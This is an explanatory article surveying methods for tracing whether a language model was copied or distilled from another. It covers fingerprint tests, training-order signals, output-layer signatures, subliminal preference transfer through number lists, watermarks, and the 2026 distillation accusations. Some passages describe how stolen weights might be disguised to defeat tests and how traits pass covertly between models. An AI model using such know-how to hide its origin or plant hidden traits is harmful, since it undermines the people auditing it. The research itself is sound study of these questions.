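In tests on more than 600 small public models, with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the method found 80–90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real. Accuracy was similar with 500 prompts chosen because the candidate models disagreed most on them.

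More prompts made the accusations less reliable. On the larger set of models, the share of correct accusations fell from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000. To see why, suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 55%. With 500 prompts, the p-value for this difference is about 0.055, so the test makes no accusation. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.00004, so the test makes one. The extra prompts show that the difference is real, but not that inheritance caused it. The parent might have trained on data more like the suspect's.

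The 5% significance level therefore accounts only for the random choice of prompts. It is not the chance of accusing an innocent developer, which also depends on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues cut the controls to four chosen at random, only 55% of accusations were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10% on the other, which included specialized medical and programming models. Comparing a programming model with general-purpose controls makes its ordinary resemblance to other programming models look suspicious. HonestAGI's case against Huawei had the same weakness.

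Many services also choose words partly at random, so the same question gets different answers. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, address this by collecting the suspect's answers and calculating the probability that the alleged parent and several public reference models each assign to every token. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a score that is high if the suspect's writing is closer to the parent's than to the reference models'.

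The method requires the weights of the accuser's own model and the reference models, but only text from the suspect model. Across six source models, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, the method detected every disguised or modified version of Qwen2.5 7B, but only 54% of such versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Traces of the order of training

Language models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which old writing remains faintly visible under the new. Developers usually shuffle training data, so the order of the texts is as arbitrary as the order of a model's hidden units. Two developers could train on the same texts in unrelated orders.

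The accuser samples its own training texts and records each one's position in the training order. It then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text and calculates the Spearman correlation between probability and position. If the suspect model has no connection to the accuser's training run, any correlation is due to chance, and the p-value is exact no matter how similar the two models' training data is.

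The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A chance correlation among *n* texts is usually around 1/√*n*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 texts and 0.001 for a million. A real correlation of 0.01 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance with 10,000 texts, but ten times the chance level with a million. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting an independent model's scores removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

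Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two of the few model families whose developers have published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for all but six. In three of those six, the fine-tuning that hid the trace also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The trace can also survive heavy retraining. One OLMo model still matched the order of its first pass through the data after training on 2.3 trillion more tokens (p < 10<sup>−4</sup>), though detecting the match took 256 million tokens of queries. The test also found a probable labeling error in Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public model that researchers often use. Its documentation says it trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but what it memorized matches the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10<sup>−60</sup>).

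This evidence is much better than general resemblance, and it shows that the limit Wu and colleagues describe doesn't apply to every output. (Their own score was too coarse to detect the order. It was 0.463 for Pythia models that had seen the data in the same order and 0.462 for models that had seen it in different orders.)

An exact p-value rules out coincidence, but not every other explanation. The Pythia models of different sizes were all trained on their data in the same order, so one should match another's order even though they share no weights. A student distilled from the accuser's model also depends on the accuser's training run, so this test, unlike Zhu and colleagues', offers no guarantee against falsely accusing the student's developer of copying weights.

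The accuser must also have recorded the order of its training data, and must reveal at least some of that record for anyone else to check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Ideally, the suspect's API would return the probability the model assigns to a given text, but few APIs do. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the tokens the model predicts, and still got low p-values with a single query per estimate.

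Already published text, such as the posts of a suspected bot, is harder to work from. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. Even when the text came from the accuser's own unmodified model, 1.28 million tokens gave a median p-value of only 0.025.

Another version repeats the last part of the accuser's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. With OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But in experiments on very small models, the test stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as the original training used.

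### Constraints from the output layer

Just before it produces a token, a language model computes a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies these by a table of weights with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, or logit. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, all 100,000 scores depend on only those 4,096 numbers, so most combinations of scores are impossible for that model.

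Take a tiny model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Suppose its table gives the tokens the scores

*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 0

The first two scores always have the same sum as the last two, so this model could produce the scores 2, 3, 5 and 0 but not 2, 3, 4 and 0. APIs report log-probabilities instead of scores, but this shifts all four values by the same amount, so the two sums still match.

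*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that one full set of these numbers can identify a model. An output from one saved checkpoint of a small Pythia model satisfied that checkpoint's constraints, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. If a deployed model's outputs change but its constraints stay the same, the company has probably altered a hidden prompt or trained only the earlier layers.

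This is unusually direct evidence about weights for a test that uses only outputs. If a suspect satisfies another model's constraints, it probably contains that model's output table, even if the rest of the suspect's weights have changed. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the table, so a failed match is weak evidence against descent. Descent may be easier to detect after fine-tuning that alters only a small part of the weights. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) reports that a variant of the test still recognizes models after such fine-tuning.

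Someone could fake these constraints by collecting enough outputs to work them out, but a related constraint is much harder to fake. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, which places it on a sphere. The output table then stretches the sphere into an ellipse with *d* dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that outputs from four open models were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other. The test could even distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

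Working out an unknown ellipse takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 outputs, or more than eight million for Llama 3 8B. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model with 70 billion weights, the queries would cost over $16 million at September 2025 prices, and fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years with their software. They could not rule out that someone will find a shortcut.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still reported them, and only for a few models. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, therefore use only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. The output table also limits which orders the model can produce. With seven tokens and a hidden state of three numbers, a random table could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible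 orders. They also prove that constructing a different table that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

However, the API would have to rank many tokens. In one test, it would have needed to list the top 2,481 to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its chat version. The signature is also very fragile. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not have produced any of the complete rankings tested.

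These signatures therefore identify a particular model rather than its family. A conserved signature indel is useful because descendants keep it, but these signatures usually disappear in the first generation of descendants. They would be excellent evidence that a company is running someone else's model unchanged under its own name, but almost useless for showing that it has fine-tuned that model.

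### Shared mistakes

Good models tend to agree when they are right, because the question determines the answer. They have more freedom when they are wrong, so shared errors are better evidence of common descent than shared correct answers. Scholars of ancient manuscripts use the same principle when they group copies by the errors they share. The resulting family tree is called a stemma, and *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) names its test after it.

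In one method, the accuser searches multiple-choice questions for ones that the source model answers wrongly in a distinctive way. The source model must choose the same wrong option when the choices are rearranged, and prefer it by a wide margin so that a little fine-tuning won't change the answer. Unrelated models must rarely choose that option. The accuser needs the source model's token scores to find these questions, but needs only text answers from the suspect.

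In a demonstration with Qwen2.5 7B, its chat version matched the model's answers on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated model matched on 21. On 40 specially selected questions, the chat version matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

The full test covered 770 pairs from 56 public models. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of related ones, so a match was about 88 times as common among related pairs as among unrelated ones. That is strong evidence, but "related" includes sibling models, and the 1% rate applies to the kinds of unrelated models in the test. Two developers' models could separately pick up a mistake that appears on many web pages, and a student model could learn one from its teacher model. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the company isn't trying to detect or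 alter answers to the test questions.

Rare tokens are another possible source of distinctive mistakes. Developers usually fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and it may include strings that hardly ever occur in the training text. The model learns little about these "glitch tokens", so it may respond to them bizarrely, for example by failing to repeat one when asked. The exact response could be a good marker if it depends on random starting weights that training barely changed. But which tokens cause these mistakes depends on the tokenizer and the data, and unrelated models can share both. Such tokens may also be scarce. When Wu and colleagues filtered out tokens with abnormally large or small output weights, they removed none of the vocabulary in most models and at most 1.6% in any.

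A token can also be impossible for a model to rank first. If the output weights for token C are exactly halfway between those for A and B, C's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* points out that outsiders can find these tokens once they know a model's output constraints. If a suspect model ranks first a token that the original can't, its output table isn't an exact copy of the original's, although further training could have removed the constraint. Without a measured rate at which unrelated models share either kind of quirk, these tokens are better as supporting evidence than as the main evidence.

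### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images and that they said cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its code and configuration closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released earlier that month. Both models were openly based on Meta's Llama 3, so traits they shared with Llama 3 would be ancestral and could not show that one came from the other.

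The MiniCPM team could test for a derived trait, its model's ability to read the characters on a collection of bamboo slips more than 2,000 years old. The team had taught the model this using images that it had labeled itself and not published. It reported that Llama3-V could also read the characters and made many of the same mistakes. In early June, two members of the Llama3-V team apologized, and the model was withdrawn.

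The unusual ability supports the accusation because Llama 3 could not have supplied it and, since the training images were private, the two teams are unlikely to have trained on the same data. The shared mistakes are evidence against a separate effort to teach the same skill, since two such efforts would probably produce errors on different characters. Copied weights are also a much simpler explanation than distillation. Distillation is possible in principle, because anyone could download MiniCPM and train another model on its answers, but the developers would have needed pictures of the slips to ask about and had no obvious reason to include them.

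The same questions would have worked if Llama3-V had been available only through an API. A developer could prepare for a dispute by teaching its model an obscure skill from private data and recording the model's mistakes before release.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the suspect's API must provide | What else the accuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | The start of each answer, from about 4,096 short queries | The same queries to other models |
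| TokenPrint, output version | The top 5 to 20 next tokens for 250 prompts | The same lists from other models |
| Agreement compared with control models | The most likely next token for 500 to 3,000 prompts | Well-chosen unrelated models |
| Probability of the suspect's text | Ordinary text answers | The weights of the source and reference models |
| Order of training data | The probability of given texts, or enough predictions to estimate it | The training texts and their order |
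| Output constraints and ellipse | Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or a way to recover them | The source model's constraints or ellipse |
| Token rankings | A ranking of up to thousands of tokens | The source model's output table |
| Stemma | Text answers to multiple-choice questions | The source model's token scores and an unrelated model |
| Glitch tokens | Text answers to prompts that contain the tokens | The source model's responses, and those of unrelated models |
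| Private skills and their mistakes | Ordinary answers, plus image input in the Llama3-V case | Unpublished training data and a record of the source model's mistakes |

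## Distillation: copying behaviour without copying weights

The argument for descent assumes that a marker reaches a model only through copied weights. Distillation is the main threat to that assumption.

A student model trained from its own random initialization inherits no weight markers, because its teacher's answers don't reveal details such as the order of the hidden units. Weight tests can therefore distinguish students from models that descend from the teacher's weights.

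The teacher's answers contain its frequent phrases, its mistakes and sometimes its name. Training on those answers makes the student more likely to repeat all of these, along with the useful material. Such traits can be evidence that one model learned from another's outputs, but they aren't evidence of copied weights in particular, because a distilled student and a fine-tuned copy of the teacher could both have them.

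A company can distil another company's model openly. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inkling could therefore reproduce some of Kimi's behaviour without containing any of its weights. If Kimi had earlier learned a phrase from Anthropic's Claude, Inkling could learn it too, even if Thinking Machines had never queried Claude.

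### Models that give another model's name

When a model gives a competitor's name as its own, people often take this as proof of distillation. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models with 56 queries each, in English and Chinese, such as "What is your name?" More than a third of the models gave a different model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%.

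A wrong name doesn't prove distillation. If it did, the survey would also implicate Anthropic, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another. Web text is a more likely explanation in many of these cases. The web contains many conversations in which an AI assistant introduces itself, and a model that hasn't firmly learned its own name may give a familiar one. One commenter on the survey noted that some models trained on text from before 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist, claim to be Siri or Alexa.

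In July 2026, users reported that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, was calling itself Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test on July 17 in which K3, given no instructions, claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs. Three days later, it called itself Kimi in all 10, probably because Moonshot had fixed the problem. A company could also prevent it by replacing "Claude" with its own model's name in the training text. Not finding a wrong name is therefore almost no evidence against distillation.

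The testers also compared style, using phrases that they had picked by hand.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| An em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3 is closer to OpenAI's model on all three. This is only weak evidence against distillation from Claude, because Moonshot could have used a different version of Claude, and later training could have changed K3's style.

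The same write-up describes a separate study by Ryan Greenblatt, in which he wrote the start of K3's answers and let K3 continue. K3 produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never give such names for themselves, so K3 can't have learned them from Claude's statements about itself. The names appear in public code and in the records that accompany Claude's answers, and K3 could have picked them up from either.

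K3's hidden reasoning also mentioned companies that the model should not name as its creator, and Greenblatt found that OpenAI came up this way three times as often as Anthropic. Developers often train open models to stop claiming to be ChatGPT. If Moonshot did this with K3, "Claude" may have been the most familiar name left for it to use.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A developer might try to remove the teacher's traits by deleting every sentence that mentions them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can fail. A student can acquire a preference from data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which they repeated with small changes:

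1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on what remains, without the instruction about cats. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal. Nief and colleagues used 50 questions and collected 100 answers to each.

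Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5 7B. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals in Qwen by changing the rank of the LoRA fine-tuning, which limits how complex the change in weights can be. Unmodified Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues used, and in 50.4% at rank 32.

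Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Here is the core of the argument in simplified form. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be a table of how much each weight affects each output, so that the teacher's outputs change by about *J*Δ. If the student now takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

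*s* = *η* · *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

where *η* is the size of the step and *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the matching entries of Δ and *s* and add up the products:

Δ · *s* = *η* · |*J*Δ|<sup>2</sup>

A square is never negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about.

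For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its output for number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its score for cats is *a*. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student trained only to match the number output will raise both weights to 0.5, and so acquire half of the teacher's score for cats. In an unrelated model, the score for cats might depend on a third weight, *c*, so matching the numbers would leave that score unchanged.

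Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent random starts. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for OLMo and Qwen. When Qwen trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers, its rate of choosing tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. With the roles reversed, OLMo's rate fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. These falls suggest that training on numbers can itself suppress some animal answers, which could hide a small transfer. A fairer comparison would be with a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

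Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made that comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that preferences do pass between unrelated models. They trained many students with varying settings and counted how many favored the animal more than every neutral control did. The table also shows the median gain among those students, in percentage points. "Training data" means the order of the texts for Pythia and the choice of texts for OLMo.

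| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: typical gain | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random start only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, although only 14% of students in those runs beat every control. The effect is usually strongest within one model, as Cloud and colleagues' theorem would suggest, but the two models don't need to start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

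Part of the signal is simply the overall frequencies of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did.

While preparing these experiments, the team discovered that a set of public Pythia models, labelled as having different random starts, did not use different seeds, so they had to retrain two models themselves. Anyone who trusted the labels and found matching hidden units in the public models could have concluded that one was a copy of another.

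### Could hidden preferences reveal a shared base?

Suppose an accuser thinks a deployed model is a fine-tune of a public model, C. The accuser could instruct the deployed model to love owls, have it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tune C on those lists. If C then strongly favors owls, the two models may share a base. This test would need only ordinary text from the deployed model.

Tang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well a test of origin might work, although they weren't trying to build one. Nearly half of the Pythia students gained more than 35 percentage points when their teacher came from the same model. When teacher and student shared neither a random start nor the order of their data, only about 1% gained more than 9.4 points. A very large gain would therefore be good evidence that two models share a trained base. But the 1% comes from repeated runs on a few small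 models, so it isn't the false positive rate for a new pair.

The method would be poor at detecting that two models share a random initialization if they share no training. In OLMo, students that shared only an initialization with their teacher did no better than students that shared nothing with it.

A small gain would also be nearly useless as evidence that two models are unrelated. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, the wolf rate at rank 32 dropped from 50.4% to 12.9% when they left out the default system prompt (the hidden text that precedes a conversation) during the final questions. The effect also disappeared when they let fine-tuning change all the weights freely, although Tang and colleagues found it under those conditions in a small Pythia model. An investigator would have to show that the test works on models known to be related to the suspect model before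 interpreting a negative result.

Models also differ in how well they transmit and acquire preferences. Tang and colleagues could explain most of the variation in transfer between versions of Pythia from different points in training by multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the two versions were in training. A strong result might therefore mean only that the suspect is a good transmitter. To check this, the accuser would need to train several unrelated students on the suspect's numbers, and train C on numbers from several unrelated teachers.

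The advantage of sharing a base model can disappear if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of its preference than one made from the student's own base.

An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can look for the acquired preference directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this by checking which words the student's LoRA update favors, without needing the distillation data. This check could reveal a preference the developer didn't know about, but many teachers could have produced the same preference.

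### Detecting distillation from answers

Some methods look for signs that a model was trained on particular text. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify which questions were used to distill a model. On S1, a set of questions with written-out reasoning, its method had an AUROC of 0.855, while five older methods scored between 0.435 and 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The paper also measures performance at a 1% false positive rate, but that rate applies to individual questions, not models, so an auditor who checked 1,000 questions the model had never been trained on would expect about ten false positives.

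Combining many questions gives a clearer answer about the model as a whole. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) added up weak signals across a set of questions and separated distilled models from independent ones without error, with 50 models in each population. Even with no errors among 50 independent models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%, and according to the study, a raw score of this kind can't guarantee any particular rate.

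The comparison was also easier than it would be in a real dispute. The distilled models learned from the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, while the independent ones learned from reference answers. In practice, an innocent developer might have trained on step-by-step reasoning from some other model. Evidence that the method can tell one teacher from another would be more useful to an accuser.

Watermarks offer better control over false accusations. A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that a program adds to a model's answers using a secret key. Anyone with the key can detect the bias, and a student model that trains on enough watermarked text picks up some of it. Because the developer chooses the key at random, other developers are very unlikely to produce the same bias by chance.

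*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for such a bias in a suspect's answers, using a bank of 1,000 keys. If the suspect never learned from the protected teacher, the real key should be no more likely than any other to stand out. The researchers checked 100 keys against 65 combinations of model and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), none of which involved distillation from the teacher. The measured false positive rates matched the chosen cutoffs. But one false alarm in 65 is a rate of 1.5%, so the experiment can't confirm a much lower rate for any single key.

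*TextSeal* (2026), another watermark meant to protect against distillation, was tested on a larger set of a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, each 256 tokens long, to measure how often its detector mistakes an ordinary passage for a watermarked one. Measuring how often an independently trained model is mistaken for a student requires a separate test.

A watermark in a model's output is evidence that the model learned from watermarked text, but someone else may have posted that text online. A watermark is also a poor test for stolen weights, because it usually comes from the program that chooses the words. A thief who copied only the weights could run the model without the watermark, while a distilled student might still have it.

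### The accusations of 2026

Several American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 used words such as "steal", but they concerned distillation, not copied weights. They also relied on very different kinds of evidence.

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The evidence came from access logs and related records. Anthropic matched IP addresses and request metadata, found shared payment methods, and said other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

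If accurate, these records are strong evidence that the companies obtained Claude's answers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which suggests that the companies wanted the answers as training data. But the logs don't establish how much of this material went into a finished model or how much it helped. Outsiders also can't easily check the counts, because Anthropic did not publish the logs and some of the traffic went through resellers who mixed it with unrelated customers' requests.

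Anthropic had an unusually good opportunity to link the logs to a model because it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider in this position could choose and record some harmless, arbitrary wording, use it in its answers to the suspicious accounts, and then look for it in the finished model. Anthropic's account of the campaign doesn't describe a test of this kind.

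In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The administration said that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in its work. Kratsios had issued a broader warning in April, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

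Researchers quickly objected to the July claim. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. They said the public had seen neither access logs nor tests of K3 to support the allegation. China also rejected the claim, insisting that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). This general denial doesn't address Anthropic's records of Moonshot's accounts.

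Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that Fable 5 probably came too late to serve as a teacher for K3. But the 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February could still have contributed to K3, so the administration might have been right that Moonshot distilled Claude but wrong about which version it used.

The most visible evidence from the accused model, K3, was that it tended to call itself Claude, but this could have come from an older Claude or from web text. This doesn't make Anthropic's access records less credible, since they don't depend on K3's behaviour.

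On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory, AA26-251A, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, of distilling American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy and that they, too, said Kimi K3 had been trained on data from Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests.

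Much of this evidence again concerns access. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. Three agencies made similar claims, but this isn't necessarily independent confirmation, because they may have relied partly on the same companies' logs. Traffic records can't establish the claim about K3. To support it, the agencies would need training records, inside testimony or a distinctive trait in the model.

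The October accusations were based mainly on testimony. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) attributes the claim to people with direct knowledge and identifies the new models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released on October 17. That upgrade came about six weeks after Astra, which seems long enough for a round of fine-tuning.

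Insiders might know what went into a model's training, which access logs can't show, but readers can't judge how reliable unnamed sources are. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that no publicly available technical evidence had verified the allegations. If OpenAI had watermarked Astra's answers, it could check both new models for the watermark through their public APIs alone.

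## How strong the evidence must be to support a claim of weight theft

Finally, the argument for descent assumes that nobody has removed or forged the marker. Biologists can take this for granted, because nobody tampers with a species' genome to disguise its ancestry. But a company that has copied another's weights has a motive to remove the marker, and a dishonest accuser has a motive to forge a match.

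If a thief removes a marker, the test misses a real descendant, but no innocent developer is blamed. Removal is therefore a reason to distrust a negative result, but it doesn't weaken a positive one. Forgery does weaken a positive result, because it can produce a match where there was no copying.

### Removing a marker

Determined people can defeat some fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks on fingerprints that researchers had believed robust, and they don't claim that modelDNA would withstand someone willing to retrain the model extensively. Zhu and colleagues found ways to disguise a model that defeat HuRef's comparison of weight products but not their own pairing test.

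The pairing test also still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It can be extended to models without gated units, such as GPT-2, by training a new gated layer to imitate each model's original layer and comparing the two imitations. The value was about 10<sup>−61</sup> for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and between 0.36 and 0.77 for three unrelated pairs. So a trace of common origin can remain even when both of the layers being compared are newly trained replacements.

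Zhu and colleagues describe their simulated opponent as only somewhat strong, and nobody can list every way to disguise stolen weights. They conjecture that if other weights could produce the same outputs and fool the test, retraining from scratch would be as likely to arrive at those weights as at weights close to the original. That is plausible, but an opponent who deliberately searches for such weights might be more likely to find them than ordinary retraining would be.

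Bin Adil and Aamir recommend using several kinds of measurement, since a disguise that defeats one may not defeat another. Their tool reports an anomaly when two models have very different weights position by position but nearly the same singular values. This anomaly justifies further investigation but isn't proof, because unrelated models can also have similar singular values.

The main reason to copy weights is to avoid the cost of training. Disguising the copy may be possible, but if it costs nearly as much as training, there would be little to gain from copying.

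### Markers that an owner plants

Every marker in a model's weights discussed so far arose by accident, but owners can also add one deliberately before release. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the accidental kind intrinsic fingerprints and the deliberate kind invasive fingerprints. For example, a developer can add an invasive fingerprint by fine-tuning the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret random string.

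The owner of a planted marker can calculate the chance of a coincidental match. If the secret answer is twelve random digits, a model that has never encountered it has about a 1 in a trillion chance of giving it. The owner can also plant a different marker in each customer's copy to identify which copy leaked. An inherited marker can't identify the leaked copy, because the order of the hidden units is the same in every copy, licensed or stolen.

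To use planted markers, the owner has to plan ahead and change the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues want a test of origin to be effective, to work even if the training details are public, and to require no change to the model or its data. Planted markers fail the third requirement. Many also depend on secrecy, so an owner who reveals the prompt that triggers a marker to prove one case may not be able to rely on it in the next. Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks learned by a base model.

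Inherited markers cost nothing and are already present in models that developers released years ago. A careful developer would use both kinds.

### False claims of ownership

An accuser might also cheat. The usual protection is a dated commitment, a short code that a program calculates from the accuser's model and the planned test. The accuser publishes the code with a trustworthy date. The code reveals nothing about the model, but if the accuser later changes the model or the test, the code will no longer match.

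This stops an accuser from downloading a rival's model, extracting a "fingerprint" from it and claiming to have had it first. The accuser's commitment would be later than the rival's. (The rival needs a dated commitment too, or at least a provable release date.)

An early date doesn't help if the accuser rigged the test before the rival's model existed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed this with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). The ownership tests they studied check whether a suspect model gives the same unusual labels as the accuser's model on a chosen set of images. A dishonest accuser can choose images on which most models trained for the same task will give those labels. The accuser's commitment will then be valid and dated early, but the test will flag most competing models whether or not they were copied.

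Liu and colleagues used rigged test images to make false ownership claims under six published schemes. In one case, unrelated models normally gave the expected label on at most 10% of the test images, and models derived from the accuser's gave it on at least 48%. A judge might reasonably set the cutoff halfway between, at 29%. On the rigged images, an unrelated model with a different design and different training data scored 94%, far above the real derivatives. With cutoffs set this way, the false claims succeeded under all six schemes. They also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, even though the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data.

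The best defense against a false claim is for the judge to run the accuser's test on several models the judge has trained independently. If the test identifies all of those as stolen too, the judge should reject it. The accuser must not have access to these models beforehand, or they could adjust the test to avoid flagging them. Alternatively, the judge can create the test. For a fingerprint taken from a finished model, the judge needs to do this only after a dispute begins, but for a planted marker the judge would have to take part before every release.

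Developers can also train their models to resist rigged images, but this works less well. In one experiment, it reduced the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% cutoff, and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

These classifiers choose among at most ten labels, so the success rates may not apply to language models, but the same precaution is still sensible there. If an accuser presents forty questions that supposedly only its own model gets wrong in a certain way, someone else should choose the unrelated models for comparison.

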